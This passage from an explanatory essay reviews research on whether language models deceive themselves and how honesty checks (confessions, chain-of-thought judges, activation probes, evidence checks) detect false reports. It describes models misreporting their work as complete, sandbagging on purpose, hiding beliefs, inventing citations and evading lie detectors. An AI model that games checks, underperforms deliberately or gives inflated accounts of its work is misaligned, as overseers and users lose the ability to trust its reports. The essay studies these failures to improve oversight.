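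The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The shift of 0.28 is for statements about historical atrocities, while the two percentages beside it come from a wider set of 13 categories. Sturgeon and colleagues also report a difference of 0.124 between the shifts for the two sets of false statements, but they measured it at an earlier layer of the network. So the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact gaps between them.

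Defending a claim is also an imperfect sign of belief. The misaligned Llama defended harmful falsehoods 56% of the time but ordinary truths only 35% of the time. It probably did not believe the falsehoods more firmly than the truths, and may instead have learned to defend harmful claims in particular.

Emergent misalignment still matters for the self-deception prediction because it may show that training can change beliefs about subjects absent from the training examples. Training on bad medical advice moved denials of atrocities towards "true" on the probe, although nobody had taught the models these denials. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure how coherent or likely a statement seems, rather than anything close to belief.

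### A character that believes what the network does not

These experiments raise the question of whose beliefs the training changes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model is something like an author, and that the assistant users talk to is one of its characters. The network learns to simulate many people and fictional characters in its original training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant.

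An author can know things that a character does not. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know this is wrong and intend the mistake, or may believe it too. In the same way, the Assistant could falsely believe, and report, that all ten files are converted while the wider network still represents three as unconverted.

They also suggest asking what sort of character would give a particular reply, and predict that rewarding the reply makes the Assistant more like that character. Approval training might reward a false report that a task is complete, which could come from a liar, a careless worker or a sincere optimist. If the rest of training has established that the Assistant is honest, the optimist may fit that character best. Training could then produce sincere false beliefs even if graders never caught a lie, which would be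 a different route from the one Trivers described.

Marks and colleagues' own example suggests the opposite. They expect that training a model to answer untruthfully when someone asks for its system prompt would make the Assistant more willing to lie. The difference may be whether the Assistant could plausibly not know the truth. It can read its system prompt, so a false answer about the prompt looks like a lie. An overestimate of its own work could easily be an honest mistake.

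They also describe how a network could deceive without any of the characters it simulates lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could have Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be sincere, even though the network could have given the answer as Alice. Similarly, a coding model might write its final reports as a character who never looked at the failing tests.

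A model that sincerely makes a false claim while its network holds accurate information resembles the divided mind in von Hippel and Trivers's theory, where the division helps a person deceive others. But a language model learns to represent characters' false beliefs before anyone rewards it for misleading people. Finding accurate information behind a sincere false claim would therefore show self-deception only if reward had given the Assistant the false belief.

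It is also unclear whether anything in the network does the deceiving. Marks and colleagues discuss views ranging from one in which the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, to one in which it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. In between, a simple learned mechanism might choose which character speaks. The operating-system view involves a mistaken character but no deceiver, which is closer to Mele's account of self-deception than to Pinker's. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, or how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains.

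Finally, a different prompt may bring out a character who has the accurate belief, while a person cannot change characters so easily.

### Testing whether approval is enough

Slocum and colleagues show that training can give a model false beliefs that guide its reasoning and persist when challenged. But they trained on documents that stated the false claims thousands of times. The self-deception prediction is that a model would come to believe its own inflated claims because sincerity won approval, and none of these experiments rewarded a model for believing what it said.

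A direct test could use programming tasks. The model writes a program and then a report on how well it works. The grader cannot run the program and rewards reports that sound convincing. The model has to judge its program without seeing the final test results, so it has more room for wishful thinking than the shopping assistant had.

In the main group, the experimenters would penalise signs of lying. After each report, they would separately ask the model how likely the program is to pass the tests, and reduce the reward if the report claimed much more than this estimate. The control group would have the same tasks, grader and number of penalties, but the experimenters would assign the penalties to reports at random. Both groups would practise writing persuasive reports, but only the main group would gain by believing them. Comparing the groups would therefore separate the effect of rewarding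 sincerity from the effect of arguing for one's own work.

The experimenters would give both groups a fixed set of programs, all written by the original model before this training, and measure belief without reusing the question, because the main group might just learn to answer it favourably. They could ask how many hours a colleague should set aside for repairs, or let the model decide whether to run more tests before replacing a user's working program. They could also use a probe that played no part in the training.

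Two more models would test whether the measures work. One would be trained on synthetic documents to believe that its programs pass far more often than they do. If the measures missed this overconfidence, they would be too weak to test the prediction. The other would get the same training as the main group, but with instructions to play an overconfident contractor. If the result about pretence carries over, its estimates should stay fairly accurate when those instructions are removed.

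Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the fixed programs pass and the original model estimates that 55% do. The prediction would gain support if the main group's estimates rose to 70%, the control group's stayed near 55%, and the main group also acted as if its programs were better. The earlier payoff example suggests that the gap should grow as the experimenters catch more lies.

The prediction would be refuted, at least for this kind of training, if the main group's private estimates rose no more than the control group's even though sincere overconfidence would have earned the most reward. The main group might instead have learned to be honest or to evade the lie check. To test whether sincere overconfidence would have earned the most, the experimenters could have the grader score reports from the model with implanted overconfidence, with the same penalties for lying, and see whether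 those reports earn more than honest reports and knowing lies. The experimenters would need to repeat this with long training runs and several models, in case sincere overconfidence is slow to appear.

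## What honesty checks can detect when the model may believe its claim

Honesty checks look for a gap between what a model claims and what it believes. If training has changed both, so that a model believes its own false report that all ten files are converted, these checks have no gap to detect. Inspecting the files would still reveal the error, because the result doesn't depend on what the model believes.

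### How four kinds of check work

The simplest honesty check is to ask the model whether it lied. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this on Claude models in five settings, three of which used models trained to lie or conceal something. When asked to classify their own statements, the models separated lies from honest statements with an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score rose to 0.88 after the researchers trained the models on unrelated examples of honesty and added a prompt encouraging honesty. The models trained to lie or conceal had learned to lie about certain things, but in some settings they had not learned to defend those lies.

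How the question is asked affects how well these checks work. Wang and colleagues got better results by quoting the conversation back to the model than by asking a follow-up question in the same conversation. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, similarly found that models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. Asking for a probability can also help, since low reported belief was a fairly good sign of deception in the study by Asad and colleagues.

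A developer can also reward the model for admitting problems. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had taken shortcuts.

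In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, it noted that it could not easily guarantee the counts. It wrote the letter anyway and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence marked "(12)" has only 11 words. In its confession, it admitted that it had not followed the instruction. The labeling looks like indifference to truth, which was exposed when the model had to compare its work with the instruction for the confession.

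Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that it failed to confess is higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations. OpenAI reports that almost all of these failures to confess came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. A self-deceived model would fail in the same way, honestly reporting that it had converted all ten files when it had not.

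OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The grader gave the main answers higher scores for accuracy as they became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to comply. In this case, learning to fool a grader did not make the model believe its own answers, though the separate reward for honesty may have helped keep its beliefs accurate.

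OpenAI trained models to confess without using labels that showed which confessions were accurate. It rewarded accounts supported by evidence, on the theory that telling the truth is easier for a model than inventing a consistent false account. This method offers less protection against self-deception, because a model that believes an inflated claim doesn't need to invent anything.

A second model can also read the chain of thought and judge whether it contradicts the answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind accept that an explicit plan to deceive is good evidence of deception. But they warn that relying only on the chain of thought would label every unwritten deception as harmless. A model that believes its claim has no plan to deceive, so none would appear in its chain of thought. Its reasoning might still show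 that it never ran the final tests, but a judge looking for lies may not flag that.

Probes check a model's activations for signs that it doesn't believe its claim. Some are truth probes, like those Slocum and colleagues used, and others are deception probes, which detect patterns that accompany lying. Both can work without a written chain of thought, and they cost far less to run than a large model that reads every transcript. But neither should be expected to flag a false claim that the model believes, which may be one reason a probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' approval-trained programming model.

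An evidence check tests a claim regardless of whether the model believes it. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, for example, the check compared each report with the record of which files the model had opened.

Such a check can only catch errors that its evidence covers. A model could pass Smyth and colleagues' test by reading one line of every file. In a coding session studied by Yang and colleagues, a model's changes passed 225 tests. The model uploaded them and reported "Done", but it had not put them where the user's request required. In another session, two tests passed and the model reported all tasks complete, although its code failed to create required database indexes in some cases. Anyone who checked only that the tests passed would have accepted both reports.

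The table compares what the four checks should find when a report is false.

| Check | Knowing lie | Indifference to truth | Sincere false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, or rewarding a confession | Finds it if the model admits the lie | Often finds it, if the question makes the model consider the facts | The model repeats the claim, unless the question leads it to look again |
| Judging the chain of thought | Finds it if the model writes down what it knows | May find nothing if the model never considered the facts | The reasoning supports the claim, though it may show a skipped test |
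| Probing activations | Finds it if the probe works for this kind of lie | A truth probe may find it; a deception probe may not | The claim registers as true |
| Comparing the claim with evidence | Finds it if the evidence covers the claim | Finds it if the evidence covers the claim | Finds it if the evidence covers the claim |

The last column assumes that the model's belief has changed completely. If the network still represents the truth somewhere, as Pinker's account of self-deception requires, a suitable probe might find it.

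### Why earlier test models may not have been lying

To measure how well a lie detector works, researchers need statements they know are lies. They often train a model to behave deceptively and treat its false statements as lies. Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Did you lie?* that many such models may not have been lying.

Training may have changed these models' beliefs or only taught them a reflex, as with the models trained to answer falsely after a cue. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

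Some of these models are password-locked, meaning they perform badly at a task such as mathematics unless the prompt contains a password. They learn this by imitating a weaker model's answers, so they may produce a wrong answer without working out the right one. The creators of a similar group of models wrote that those models probably do not think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that their password-locked model knew its answers were wrong. When they had it continue the conversation, its continuations reported an error in 77% of its wrong solutions, but also in 40% of its correct ones. This and other evidence persuaded them that the model generally recognised its false statements, though they do not consider the question settled.

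Tests of a lie detector are hard to interpret when we don't know whether the model believes its statements. A low score may only mean that many of the statements were not lies, and a high score may mean that the detector picked up something other than lying.

### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained models whose beliefs they could check. They wrote a description of a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. A Qwen model with this description in its prompt answered about 2,000 invented questions, along with ordinary trivia questions. Another model lightly edited the responses to fit the description better. The researchers then removed the description and trained the Qwen model to reproduce the edited responses, including the reasoning.

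The researchers did this for seven hidden behaviours. Two concerned the user's gender, and a third was deliberately underperforming on mathematics questions asked in English. Others included inventing academic citations about AI safety and subtly promoting the model over its competitors. Using two versions of Qwen would have given 14 models, but they dropped one that did not lie consistently enough, leaving 13.

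A belief that a model hides can still affect its work. One user asked a model to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French. The model reasoned that the user was female and wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, the model reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

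Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This was not enough to verify the belief, because training had taught the models what to write in their reasoning, so the researchers also tested whether it affected unfamiliar tasks. On questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the older Qwen model assumed the gender it had been trained on in 60% of cases, and the newer one did so in 78%. By comparison, an earlier group's model, trained to treat users as female, treated them as male 23% of the time. The models that hid their mathematical ability reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as hedge fund interview puzzles.

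Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this method. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore include in the test only lies that at least one method can already detect. A model that never revealed its real belief would be a more important test, but researchers would have no grounds for labelling its statements as lies.

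### How the detectors performed

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies that 13 models had learned in training. They tested two probes, a token-probability detector, and a chain-of-thought judge. The Apollo probe averages its readings over the model's whole reply. The did-you-lie probe reads the model's activations while it answers a yes-or-no question about whether it lied. For the token-probability detector, the researchers ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement and look for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

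The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest statements passed. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The chain-of-thought judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the model's belief, which gave this judge an advantage. Its score might be much lower for models whose chain of thought does not reveal their beliefs.

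Despite its low score, the Apollo probe had a 75% chance of ranking a trained lie as more suspicious than an honest statement. The researchers had used ordinary conversations to set its threshold for flagging lies, and this threshold probably did not suit the trained models. A developer would have the same problem with a new model, because choosing a better threshold requires known examples of that model's lies.

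The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 when a prompt, not training, produced the hidden gender behaviour, so training probably caused its weaker performance on the trained models. Approval training could also make lies harder to detect, but these models learned from examples, so the drop may be a different size.

More recent results for probes are much better. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS* described probes trained on 163,016 conversations. Some of these probes read many words and several layers of the network at once. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their conversations had the same structure once the reasoning was removed, yet the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with a score of 99.5%. The researchers also report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found that probes transferred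 poorly. The earlier failures may therefore have come more from the probes and their training data than from a general limit on probing.

Even these probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, so they should miss false claims that it believes. They may still catch some, because the training labels mostly depend on whether a statement contradicts clear evidence earlier in the conversation. Suppose the model says a file conversion is "complete" when the conversation contains a record of three unconverted files. The labelling rule would count this as a knowing falsehood, even if the model had misread the record. A probe trained on such examples might learn to detect contradictions that the model has missed, but it would not have this advantage if the model had never opened the record.

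Lie detectors can also be used in training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that this can produce either an honest model or one that evades the detector. The payoff example suggests that it could also produce a model that passes because it believes its inflated claims.

### Why belief is hard to establish

People can infer a belief from actions only when they know the goal, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that people know far less about language models' goals than about animals' goals. In an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements. If two statements conflict, there may be no other behaviour to show which one the model believes.

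Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. In one scenario from the MASK test set, a model plays a secret service agent who has concealed a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing its character's posture and expression. MASK would label this as dishonest, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also identifies role-play as an obstacle to building lie detectors, because it makes it unclear what counts as the model's belief.

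Prompts can also appear to change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Instructing Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, an honesty check that compares Gemini's answers under different prompts would wrongly identify a sincere statement as a lie.

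Hopkins and colleagues had similar problems in a study published by Anthropic. They asked models questions neutrally, asked them again under pressure, and treated contradictory answers as candidate lies. A judging model then reviewed the labels using all the background information and changed about 25% of them. Many of the changes involved apparent flattery, where an uncertain model might have given a different answer the second time by chance.

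They next trained Gemma models to recognise their own lies. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies included in this training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. The trained models had apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of lies instead of a general sign of lying.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may also have no access to the real cause of its answer. In one of their settings, the prompt contained examples in which a star marked the correct option. The model was then asked a question about recording data on fish populations, with a star beside a wrong option. It chose that option and gave reasons that did not mention the star. The process that wrote those reasons may have had no information about the star's influence. If so, the model was not concealing anything, and training it to admit lies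 could not make it report a cause it cannot detect. The researchers did not examine the network to test this possibility.

All of these studies try to count a false statement as a lie only when there is evidence that the model knows it is false. This is a sensible rule for testing lie detectors, but a high score then can't be used to estimate how many sincere false claims a detector would miss. OpenAI's confession tests come closer to measuring this, because they count any broken instruction whether or not the model noticed breaking it.

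### What the checks would catch in 100 inflated reports

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 100 inflated reports. Thirty are knowing lies, 50 come from indifference to truth and 20 from sincere false belief. The lie check flags 80% of the knowing lies, 40% of the indifferent reports and 10% of the sincere ones. The flags on sincere reports are false alarms about lying. The evidence check catches 60% of the reports regardless of cause.

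Now suppose further training leaves the number of inflated reports at 100 but changes the mix to 5 knowing lies, 25 indifferent reports and 70 sincere ones.

| Cause | Reports before | Flagged by lie check | Caught by evidence check | Reports after | Flagged by lie check | Caught by evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing lie | 30 | 24 | 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Indifference to truth | 50 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
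| Sincere false belief | 20 | 2 | 12 | 70 | 7 | 42 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 60 | 100 | 21 | 60 |

The lie check flags fewer than half as many reports after the further training. A developer who relied on it would think the model had improved, but users would receive just as many inflated reports, and the evidence check would show no improvement.

The assumption that the evidence check works equally well for every cause may be too generous. Models probably form sincere false beliefs most often when the evidence is ambiguous or hard to obtain, which may also make those beliefs harder to check. If the evidence check caught only 30% of the sincere reports, it would still catch 39 of the 100 reports after the further training, nearly twice as many as the lie check flags.

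Using both checks would catch more than either one alone. If their errors are independent, both checks would catch about 78 of the original 100 reports and about 68 of the later ones between them. The lie check would also help explain the failures it flags, which matters because a developer may need to respond differently to a model that conceals problems than to one that misses them.

### What a passed honesty check justifies

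Passing an honesty check is evidence that a model is sincere, if the check works for that model and that kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could be one useful part of a broader audit. But they think current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance it believes it has a goal of escaping its developers' control.

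Even a perfect lie detector would leave some risks. Cooney and colleagues note that training could probably produce a model that has harmful goals but is not aware enough of them to report them honestly. The model's denial would pass the lie detector, and its developers would have to look for the goals in its behaviour.

How well a lie check indicates accuracy depends on why false reports occur. Suppose the developer also has 100 accurate reports, and the check wrongly flags 10 of them. With the original mix of causes, 90 accurate reports and 54 inflated ones pass, so a report that passes has a 62.5% chance of being accurate, compared with 50% before the check. After the further training, 79 inflated reports pass, and the chance falls to about 53%. Passing the check is then almost useless as evidence of accuracy, although most of the reports that pass are sincere.

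A model may convert only seven of ten files but sincerely believe it converted them all. A user who learns that the model believes this has good reason to think it is not hiding the other three. The user still needs to open the converted files and check that they work before deleting the originals.
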